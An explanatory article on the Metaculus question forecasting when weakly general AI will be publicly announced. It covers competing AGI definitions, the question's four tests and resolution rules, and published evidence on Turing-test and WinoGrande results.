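# Forecasts of When Weak Artificial General Intelligence Becomes Publicly Recognised

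## What do forecasters mean by weak AGI and its public recognition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job. Weak AGI is a lower bar. It requires one system to perform several different kinds of task at about the level of an educated adult, but not to match people at everything. On 18 January 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and by 2026 about 1,800 people had entered a forecast. To interpret the date they collectively predict, readers need to know what these forecasters would accept as weak AGI and which day in such a system's history they are trying to predict.

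### A term without an agreed meaning

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined twice, independently. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel.

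Since then, the definitions have multiplied. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Surveys of experts have often asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its definition of human-level AI on psychologists' tests of human mental abilities and explicitly leaves out economic value.

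The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. If a system could do most office jobs but the law barred it from nearly all of them, it would meet a definition based on abilities but not one based on jobs actually replaced. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a real case from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of a leading model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

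More evidence about capabilities has not ended such disputes. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

"General intelligence" is too vague a term to score predictions against, so forecasters need to replace it with conditions that people can check, which is called operationalisation. Alan Turing did this in 1950 when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner, exchanging text with a machine and a person, could tell which was which. However, the conditions may not match the original idea. Modern language models pass some versions of Turing's test, but many people who accept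 those results still deny that the models are generally intelligent.

### A lower bar, and an unrelated "weak AI"

Several people have proposed a threshold below full AGI. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Andy Matuschak, who publishes working notes online, set an even lower threshold. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. He added that Metaculus sets stricter criteria.

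Metaculus's question on weak AGI requires a single system to pass four specified tests, covering conversation, the understanding of ambiguous sentences, school mathematics and an Atari video game. Metaculus later added the word "weakly" to the title, which made the title's claim more modest but did not change the tests. The question's old web address still refers to "the first artificial general intelligence system". A separate Metaculus question covers a more demanding "general AI" system, which also needs robotic skill.

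Weak AGI has little to do with "weak AI", a phrase that the philosopher John Searle introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used it for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making hypotheses about it more precise. He called the view that a suitably programmed computer literally is a mind and understands things "strong AI". Searle accepted the weak view and attacked the strong one with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The man produces written answers that look just like a native speaker's without understanding any of them.

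The man in the room would do well on a written test of conversation, but Searle argues that this does not show that he understands the conversation. Weak AGI depends only on such performance, so a system could pass all four of the Metaculus tests without refuting Searle's argument. The terms are also easy to confuse because many writers now use "weak AI" for software that does one narrow job, which is close to the opposite of weak AGI.

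### Breadth and skill are separate scales

The term "human-level" conflates how many things a system can do with how well it does them. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind examined nine earlier definitions and found that all stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard for performance. Their framework, "Levels of AGI", rates systems for performance on one axis and breadth on the other.

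| Level of performance | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
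| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is near the bottom of the table because it plays better than almost any human, and in the narrow column because it does nothing else. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is near the top of the general column because it could attempt nearly any text task but was mediocre at most of them. The ratings in the last column do not cover the much stronger models of 2026. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, so one that wrote short essays at the Competent level could still rate as Emerging overall. The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. For example, the framework compares a system's written English only with that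 of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI. Weak AGI in the Metaculus sense requires a similar level of skill, since a typical college-educated person should find all four tests easy. The two differ a good deal in breadth, because Competent AGI requires adequate performance on most cognitive tasks, whereas the Metaculus question samples human abilities with only four tests. A system could pass all four and be poor at much else, or it could be competent at nearly everything and fail to count as weak AGI because it cannot learn one old video game quickly enough.

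The framework by Morris and colleagues is more careful than the four tests, which may look like a crude sample, but it leaves the choice of tasks open. They offered no benchmark because they thought choosing the tasks was too complex and needed a wider range of people. They also did not fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Their breadth scale, which has only two positions, narrow and general, has drawn criticism too. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces these with five grades of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the top grade as the ability to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks across all domains.

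Google DeepMind's follow-up goes further towards measurement. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with tasks the system has never seen and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each faculty would have its own score, so a low score for learning would be visible even if the score for reasoning were high. In March 2026 they still judged existing tests insufficient for this, with large gaps in several faculties. A forecasting question has to state its conditions when it opens, and nothing of this kind was available in January 2020.

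### From a question to a date

Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and combines them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin originated it. Unlike a prediction market, it involves no trading. It also differs from an opinion poll because users state what they expect rather than what they hope for, and receive scores once the outcome is known.

Each forecasting question on Metaculus has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how and when it is settled. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two careful readers who interpreted them differently would be predicting different things, and one would lose points through no fault of their own. Once a question is officially settled, or resolved, the site scores the forecasts. If the facts remain too unclear, or the question's wording turns out not to fit them, the administrators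 can close the question without scoring anyone.

To see how a question of this type yields a date, suppose forecasters are predicting when a town's planned ferry will first carry a paying passenger, according to the town council's website. Each forecaster spreads 100 per cent of probability over the possible dates. The combined forecast gives a 25 per cent chance that the ferry has sailed by 1 March 2028, 50 per cent by 1 June and 75 per cent by 1 December. The median is then 1 June 2028, the date by which the forecasters think the ferry is as likely as not to have sailed. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the probability, runs from 1 March to 1 December. The forecasters still see one chance in four that the ferry sails before this range and one in four that it sails after it or never. A first trip on 10 April would be about seven weeks before the median but within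 the interquartile range, so it would not discredit the forecast.

The range in this example extends further after the median than before it, which is common when a project can be years late but only months early. The weak AGI forecast is skewed in the same way. At one point in 2026, Metaculus showed a median date of 3 September 2027 and an interquartile range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. A quarter of the probability therefore lay after 1 November 2029, which readers can't tell from the median alone.

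### Four dates for one arrival

Even with the tests fixed, "when weak AGI arrives" could mean the day a system acquires the ability (perhaps before anyone has checked), the day its developer finds out, the day the public learns of it, or the day someone with the authority to decide accepts that the system meets the criteria. In the following invented history, these events happen on four different days.

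| Event | Date | Who would call this the arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company finishes training a model that could pass all four tests, though nobody has tried them | 10 January 2031 | A historian asking when the ability first existed |
| The company's engineers run the tests and see the model pass | 20 April 2031 | The company's managers |
| The company publishes a report on the model and its results | 15 September 2031 | Metaculus |
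| After a dispute, a panel rules that the model qualifies | 1 February 2032 | Anyone who waits for a verdict |

One model has produced four valid arrival dates spanning almost thirteen months. The eight months from January to September are the disclosure delay, the time between when a developer first has a capability and when the public is told about it.

Metaculus's weak AGI question counts the date on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report first describes the system and its capabilities. If the first such report appeared on 15 September 2031, Metaculus would record that date. The system need not be on sale or open to users. A direct demonstration is enough, and so is a confident and credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. Morris and colleagues favour the same approach for AGI in general, because requiring actual use would introduce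 legal and social obstacles unrelated to the system's capabilities.

If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. Their ruling can come long after the announcement without changing the recorded date, because the question's text refers to a system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria". In the invented history, the question would have stayed open from September to February, and users would have kept forecasting 2032 and 2033 after the correct date had passed. An open question on Metaculus is therefore weak evidence that no qualifying system has been announced, since there may be one that nobody has yet tested or sought a ruling on.

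Forecasts of the public date also depend on how soon forecasters expect companies to announce what they have built. Two people may agree about the pace of the technology and still name different dates, because one expects companies to publish at once and the other expects them to keep quiet for a year. The median date doesn't separate the time expected for development from the expected delay before an announcement.

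The events do not always come in the order of the table. A company might release a model without trying it on an Atari game, and hobbyists might then discover that it can play, so the developer and the public would find out together. It would also be harder to say which day counts. Suppose the company described the model and some of its capabilities in general terms in June, but its scores on all four tests first appeared in an outside laboratory's paper in September. The question's wording allows either date, and the panel would have to pick one.

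## What must a system do to count in the main forecasting question?

Metaculus opened the weak AGI question in January 2020, hoping to narrow the range of expert predictions about when general AI might arrive. The question's introduction cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Forecasters needed to predict the same event, so the question's text, which Our World in Data reproduced in full, defines an "AI system" as a single unified software system that meets four criteria, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

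### The four tests

The first criterion requires a system to "reliably" pass the kind of Turing test that could earn it the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the contest's rules as of 2018. The final had four judges, four bots, four people and four rounds. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one person by instant message. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver.

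The essay rates this as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. Mitsuku, which won the bronze prize in 2018, was not close to winning silver. A bot must also hide some of what it can do. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that a bot that knew the exact population of Norway would not seem very human, since most people don't know it. A very capable system could therefore fail as released, although the essay suggests that a little extra training would fix this.

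The word "reliably" is hard to apply because the criterion sets no pass rate or number of attempts. It cannot sensibly mean winning every time, because even a perfect imitator would miss silver in nearly a third of contests. If a bot is so humanlike that judges can only guess, each judge has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and the chance that the bot fools at least two out of four is 11 in 16, or about 69 per cent.

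The Loebner Prize's organisers last held the contest in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened two years after that last contest, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous after about a month. The weak AGI question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test "of the type" that Loebner's judges ran. Somebody has to set up a comparable test, and people can then disagree about whether it was close enough, because five minutes of chat with a casual volunteer is much easier to pass than 25 minutes with a judge who is trying to identify the machine.

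The second criterion tests common sense with Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. In "The piano would not go through the doorway because it was too wide", "it" means the piano, but if "narrow" replaces "wide", "it" means the doorway. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about pianos and doorways. A system must score at least 90 per cent on a "robust version" of the test, where guessing would give about 50. Winogrande is one example, and any comparable set on which people also score at least 90 per cent is acceptable. Robustness matters because some sentences contain accidental clues. If "piano" occurs near "wide" more often than "doorway" does, a program can pick the right answer from that association alone.

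For the third criterion, the system takes the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from around 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, so it has to read the diagrams and layout as well as do the sums. The pass mark is the 75th percentile, a score higher than those of about three-quarters of that year's students, which was 600 in 2016. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) wrongly gives the pass mark as 75 per cent of answers correct. The mark is slightly at odds with the promise that a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four criteria, since most people who sit the exam fall short of it.

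This criterion originally required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, though it could include other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct" from SAT questions. The limit helps to separate solving a problem from remembering its answer, but it is very hard to enforce on models trained on huge amounts of text from the web. One trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, assumed that every current model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and added that nobody would bother to remove them just to satisfy Metaculus.

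The last criterion is learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game in which the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Points are rare, so a program that tries random moves and repeats whatever scores has little to learn from. The game therefore tests exploration and planning more than quick reactions. A system must learn it from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play. A simulator may run the game faster than normal, but the limit applies to game time, which rules out methods that need years of simulated practice.

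The system must visit all 24 rooms within the 100 hours, but it does not have to finish the game or reach a particular score. It is unclear whether it must visit all the rooms in one attempt or can do so over several. It is also unclear whether a model that has read players' guides to the game is still learning from "just visual inputs".

### One system for all four

Metaculus has also run separate questions on some of these abilities. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters, and *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT* drew 394. The weak AGI question is harder because a single system has to meet every criterion, whereas two systems from rival companies could settle those two questions.

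People often overlook the requirement that a single system meet all the criteria. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared a tally that, according to Blockchain.News, listed GPT-4.5 as passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. Even if all three entries are right, they are for different models. The tally is decent evidence that each of those three tests is within reach, but it doesn't show that any one system has passed all three.

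The text explains "unified" by example. The system should be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays the game. It must not be "cobbled together" from specialised parts, one for each kind of test. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* overstates this as a requirement that the system can explain how it works, but the text specifically rules out an added test of introspection. Talking about the task is only a sign that the same integrated system handles both language and play.

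A model that meets all four criteria with the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) clearly satisfies this clause. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, makes some cases harder to judge. Suppose a company trains four copies of a model, each on a different test, and adds a small program that sends each task to the right copy. This should fail, because it is four separate specialist models. If the company instead trained one copy on all four tasks, that model would have no sub-systems to separate, and it could chat about its progress in the game. The text doesn't forbid training for the tests, so this model would probably qualify. If it turned out to be poor at everything else, a sceptic's best argument would be that it isn't, in the question's words, "a single system applicable to many problems".

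Models that call separate programs are harder to judge. The definition refers to a "software system", not a model, so using tools does not by itself disqualify a system. A calculator should be acceptable because it is useful for many problems. If a language model let a program trained only on *Montezuma's Revenge* play the game, the system should fail even if the model could describe every room, because the skill would be in the specialised program. The least clear case is a model that writes its own game-playing program during the 100 hours. That program is specialised, but the general system produced it, much as a person might draw a map.

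The system must already exist, whatever the ruling on tools. A common view is that today's models have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Todd replies in *Do we already have AGI?* that if nobody has built the scaffolding, we don't yet have AGI. The Metaculus rules imply the same, since even a developer's statement has to concern "an existing system".

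### How Metaculus would settle the question

Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by developers that their existing system qualifies can settle the question. If someone contests the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" decide by majority vote. The recorded date is when the system was first publicly described, even if the vote comes later.

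A developer's statement can therefore be enough, without a published test. A company could in principle settle the question by stating that its model can learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours and meet the other criteria, without showing the game being played. However, the statement has to be about these criteria. The remark about AGI in September 2026 by Greg Brockman, a developer's president, would not count because he named no test.

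The panel has a great deal of discretion because the text sets no qualifications for the two experts, no standard of evidence and no deadline for a ruling. Metaculus lists the question's author only as "Anthony", presumably its co-founder Anthony Aguirre. The text provides for no substitute for the author, although Metaculus has scheduled the question to stay open until 1 January 2200.

### Changes to the wording

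The question was originally when the first "artificial general intelligence" system would be devised, tested and "publicly known of". By January 2023, Metaculus was using the current title, which has "weakly general AI" and "publicly announced" instead. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) links to a web address that preserves a mixture of the two wordings, "weakly general AI is publicly known". Early versions also defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a single unified software system with the four abilities, whereas the March 2023 version defines only an "AI system" this way.

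The rule for the date still accepts any "other report available to the general public", and the developer doesn't have to write the report. A newspaper's detailed account of a secret model could arguably set the date, even though the new title says "announced" instead of "known of", which might seem to exclude leaks.

A more important edit came later, when Metaculus appears to have dropped the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. The limit was still in place on 25 March 2023, when Erich Grunewald quoted the criteria in full in a comment on Leong's post. While it applied, a careful forecaster had good reason to choose a late date, because no leading developer was likely to leave out SAT papers or to publish enough about its training data to prove that it had. Without the limit, the criterion is much easier to check but shows less about a model's ability, since the model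 may have trained on the exam it takes. Forecasts made before and after the edit also concern slightly different events, so part of any change between them could reflect the new rule rather than new views about AI.

### The stricter question on general AI

Seven months after the weak AGI question opened, Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when a system meeting more demanding criteria would be devised. A Manifold question of the same title reproduces an older version of Barnett's criteria in full. Barnett's question and the weak AGI question share the "unified" clause and the rule for the recorded date, but differ in most other respects.

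| | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Achievable by at least some people |
| Conversation | Loebner Silver type of Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 per cent on Winograd schemas; 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90 per cent average on a large set of questions from many academic fields |
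| Practical skill | Exploring 24 rooms of a video game | Assembling a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Programming | None | 90 per cent of interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first attempt |
| Role of the panel | Rules if somebody contests a claim | Can settle the question by its own vote |

The largest addition is assembling a model Ferrari. A system that runs entirely on a computer could satisfy the weak AGI question, but the general AI question requires it to control a robot well enough to put together the car's fiddly kit. The general AI question is clearer about proof, though. One successful Turing test is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed, and one assembled car is enough too.

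The general AI question has also become easier. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) quoted a requirement of at least 75 per cent accuracy in every academic subject, as well as a 90 per cent average. By 26 February 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* stored a copy, only the average remained. A system that scores 94 per cent in nine subjects and 54 per cent in a tenth averages exactly 90, so it would pass now but would have failed before. The old minimum excluded systems with a serious weakness in one subject, as a test of generality should.

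### Do four narrow tests add up to generality?

Many people doubt that the criteria capture anything worth calling AGI. In the comments on Leong's post, one reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had already claimed to see "sparks" of full AGI in GPT-4. Grunewald replied that the question was "not actually forecasting weak AGI" but these specific resolution criteria. In the same discussion, David Mathers argued that the benchmarks matter little in themselves, and that people merely presume the benchmarks go along with what they do care about, such as the automation of all labour or of scientific research.

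That presumption looks doubtful beside a broader measure. *A Definition of AGI* requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and tests ten abilities. Todd reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57 per cent on this scale. It was close to the human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in memory, speed, and visual and auditory processing. The Winograd and SAT criteria mostly test the first group of abilities, in which language models were already strong. Only the Atari game requires a system to improve at an unfamiliar task through its own experience, so it probably does the most to make the list a test of generality.

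Todd doubts that even a full score on all ten abilities would be enough, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. Early in 2026 he noted that models were still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. A system could meet all four Metaculus criteria and still be very bad at this. Ånestrand cautions that a system could also pass the tests in the general AI question without being able to work independently enough to replace people. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* suggests that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might still count. Traders in that very small market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 per cent.

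One advantage of tests is that people can agree on whether a system has passed one, even if they think the test is poor. A score of 90 per cent on a published set of sentences means the same thing whoever is selling the system. If a question instead resolved when experts agreed that AGI had arrived, forecasters would have to predict the experts' opinions as well as the technology. One trader on Manifold compared consulting experts from the industry to "asking the car salesmen how good the car is", objecting that they would exaggerate what their own products could do.

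The tests are also more informative together than separately. Engineers can build a narrow program for almost any single task, but interpreting an ambiguous pronoun, solving geometry problems and getting through a maze full of traps have little in common. If one system can do all of them without specialised parts, it can probably do many other things too. This inference is fairly strong if the developers did not have the Metaculus question in mind, but much weaker if they trained the system on exactly these four tasks.

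The rules permit that kind of training, so the value of the tests depends on developers not doing it. So far they have had little reason to, since the question carries no prize. The trader who thought no company would remove SAT papers from its training data to suit Metaculus was complaining that the rule was unworkable. But companies' indifference to Metaculus also gives them little reason to game the other tests.

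## Have AI systems passed the conversation, language and mathematics tests?

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick posted that the Atari game was the only weak AGI criterion still to be met, according to Blockchain.News. By March, he had credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

The tally is about right on what models can do, but much less reliable as a record of tests passed under Metaculus's rules. GPT-3's published scores are below the Winograd threshold, and the people who judged GPT-4.5 had far less time than a Loebner judge and probably much less skill.

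### What silver would have required

The Loebner Prize ran from 1991 to 2019, and its rules changed often. Judges had five minutes with each pair of hidden partners in 2008 and 2009, and 25 minutes from 2010 to 2018. In 2008 the winning program, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges and took bronze, which went to the best entry each year. No program ever won silver. In the last contest, in September 2019, members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with 17 bots over four days. They knew that none of the bots was human, so the contest could not have shown that a bot deserved silver.

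A test "of the type" that would win silver could therefore mean several things. The 25-minute format is the more natural reading, because contests had used it for almost a decade when Metaculus opened its question. A generous reader could accept five minutes, based on the 2008 contest.

Because Loebner judges had put Winograd schemas to the bots, Metaculus's administrators interpreted the criterion as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". Under this interpretation, judges with little or no knowledge of the field would not qualify.

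In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, *On the Loebner Silver Prize* found that even an unpractised judge could usually tell a bot from a person within two minutes. To win silver, a bot would have had to get through 100 minutes of expert questioning over four rounds.

### Five minutes with ordinary judges

Models have improved a great deal since then. The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), which PNAS published in May 2026, a little over a year after Jones and Bergen released their first results. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the person. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would pick the AI system half the time, so 50 per cent is the natural pass mark.

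The 284 participants were undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and people recruited online. Each played eight rounds, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. The researchers instructed some of the models to play a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this persona after trying several.

They then ran a longer version, in which 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had deprecated. Popular AI (2026) describes both experiments in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*. The table gives their results. Its last column converts each rate into the chance of fooling at least two of four judges, as a Loebner final required, assuming that the judges decide independently.

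| System | Persona | Minutes | Games in which judges picked it as the human | Implied chance of silver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 | 73% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 | 56% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 | 36% | 45% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 | 59% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 | 56% | 77% |
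| ELIZA | No | 15 | 17% | 14% |

By this calculation, GPT-4.5 would win silver more than nine times in ten. However, the rows for ELIZA suggest that the last column probably overstates the chances of winning. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and turns the user's statements into questions, would win silver in nearly a quarter of contests. If that were right, some program should have won silver in almost three decades of contests, but none did. Loebner judges were probably much harder to fool than the people in this experiment, so the models would probably have done worse in a real final too.

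The judges' methods help to explain this. Only 12 per cent of judges tried questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 27 per cent concerned linguistic style and 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation. Some judges took ELIZA for a human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI assistant. Such judgements may also explain how GPT-4.5 beat real people. It could stick to a stereotype of a casual young person, whereas a real person might happen to write formally.

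Turing's 1950 paper does not justify the five-minute format either. His criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man was imitating a woman. People often cite the paper for a different test, in which a machine passes if the average judge has no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those numbers come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

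### Would longer or tougher questioning catch the models?

Critics of the five-minute test can object to its length or to its judges. The objection about length now looks fairly weak. Llama did exactly as well in 15 minutes as in five. GPT-5's lead over its human rivals was only marginally significant, but it didn't need a lead to pass. Fifteen minutes is still well short of 25, though it would be a little surprising if a model that did well for the first 15 minutes failed in the last ten.

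*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a project that includes Jones, found something similar in 557 pairs of conversations reused from the five-minute games. Human judges had been right about 55 per cent of the time, and they stayed close to chance at most conversation lengths. Few of the conversations were very long, so this is weak evidence about a 25-minute test.

The objection about judges is harder to dismiss. Participants who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at spotting the machine, which counts against the objection. But the administrators' interpretation requires judges who know where such systems tend to fail, and using a chatbot every day is different from preparing questions to expose one.

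Hager and colleagues also showed AI judges each pair of transcripts and asked which conversation was between two people. This gives some idea of what a more perceptive reader might notice.

| Judge | Right when the AI had no persona | Right when the AI had a persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

Claude Opus 4.6 identified models without a persona almost perfectly, but it did only modestly better than guessing when they had one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89 per cent of the time overall and did about equally well in both conditions. The conversations therefore contained signs of AI writing that a person would struggle to see, which suggests that the persona would fool even many careful readers.

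However, these AI judges only read finished transcripts, so they couldn't choose the questions, which is a Loebner judge's main advantage. An expert might ask the supposed student to solve a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for models, or return to an earlier answer and look for contradictions. Neither of Jones and Bergen's experiments tested how well the models would handle such questioning.

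Other research suggests that the set-up matters. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) compared identical models in two test environments and concluded that the participants, the setting and the duration all play essential roles in the outcome. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges. Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included word association and estimating colours. The project found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing, but not that it had closed.

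In October 2025, about half a year after Jones and Bergen's first results became public, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. This test is stricter than the silver test in the weak AGI criterion, so the date is not a forecast of when a model will meet that criterion. It does suggest that forecasters did not expect a model that succeeded against ordinary judges to succeed immediately against expert ones.

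A current model with a good persona would probably have a decent chance at a 25-minute silver test, but the published experiments don't qualify as one under the administrators' interpretation. Acceptance by PNAS doesn't settle whether they qualify, because the referees had to decide whether the experiments supported the paper's claims about a "standard" Turing test, not whether they met the Loebner rules.

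### Winograd schemas and how WinoGrande filtered them

Winograd schemas come in pairs, like the two sentences about the piano and the doorway, so that a program that always chose the piano would get one sentence right and the other wrong, and score no better than by guessing.

By 2019 models were scoring above 90 per cent on the original collection of schemas, yet they still lacked anything like human common sense. In response, *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a far larger collection, which Metaculus gives as its example of a "robust version". In these schemas a blank replaces the pronoun ("because the _ was too wide"), and the system chooses which of two nouns fills it.

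*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) explains how the designers built it. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website wrote about 44,000 sentences. To keep the sentences varied, the designers gave the workers random topics from the how-to site WikiHow. Other workers then checked that the sentences were hard but had a clear answer.

The designers still had to remove sentences that a program could answer from word associations alone. They looked for these in four steps:

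1. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers, each on a random part of the collection, to guess the answers from these numbers.
3. They looked for sentences that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right, and discarded the easiest of them.
4. They repeated the process on what remained.

The classifiers were too simple to reason about pianos and doorways, so a sentence that most of them could answer probably contained a clue. The filtered set has 12,282 sentences.

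The filter often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), slightly more than half of the remaining sentences have no twin, and many are not true Winograd schemas. This is a reasonable criticism of WinoGrande as a test of common sense, but it does not affect whether a system meets the criterion, because Metaculus names WinoGrande as an acceptable test.

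### Which models scored 90 per cent?

People score 94 per cent on WinoGrande, and the best model in 2019 scored 79.1. By early 2022, UNICORN had reached 91.2 per cent, but its developers had trained it specifically on common-sense questions, which made it a poor candidate for weak AGI. GPT-4 was much more general, but it scored only 87.5 per cent in 2023, even with a few worked examples in its prompt. In May of that year, Google reported 90.9 per cent for its general model, PaLM 2.

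The tally's entry for GPT-3 is therefore wrong. In its 2020 paper on the model, OpenAI reported a best score of 77.7 per cent on WinoGrande. GPT-3 scored up to 89.7 per cent on the original Winograd schemas, but that is still just below the threshold, and WinoGrande's designers considered that collection too easy. Replacing GPT-3 with PaLM 2 would correct the entry.

High scores can also come from contamination, meaning that a model saw the test items during training. OpenAI found 132 of the original Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. WinoGrande should be safer because its designers never published the answers to its 1,767 test sentences. But this makes the test set inconvenient to use, and researchers often report scores on a separate set of 1,267 validation sentences, whose answers are public.

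*WinoWhat* (2025) examined this problem by rewording every validation sentence while keeping its meaning. All the models tested did worse on the new wording. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers searched training data for the original sentences. They found that memorisation had little effect on the scores, so the models seem to have been sensitive to wording for some other reason.

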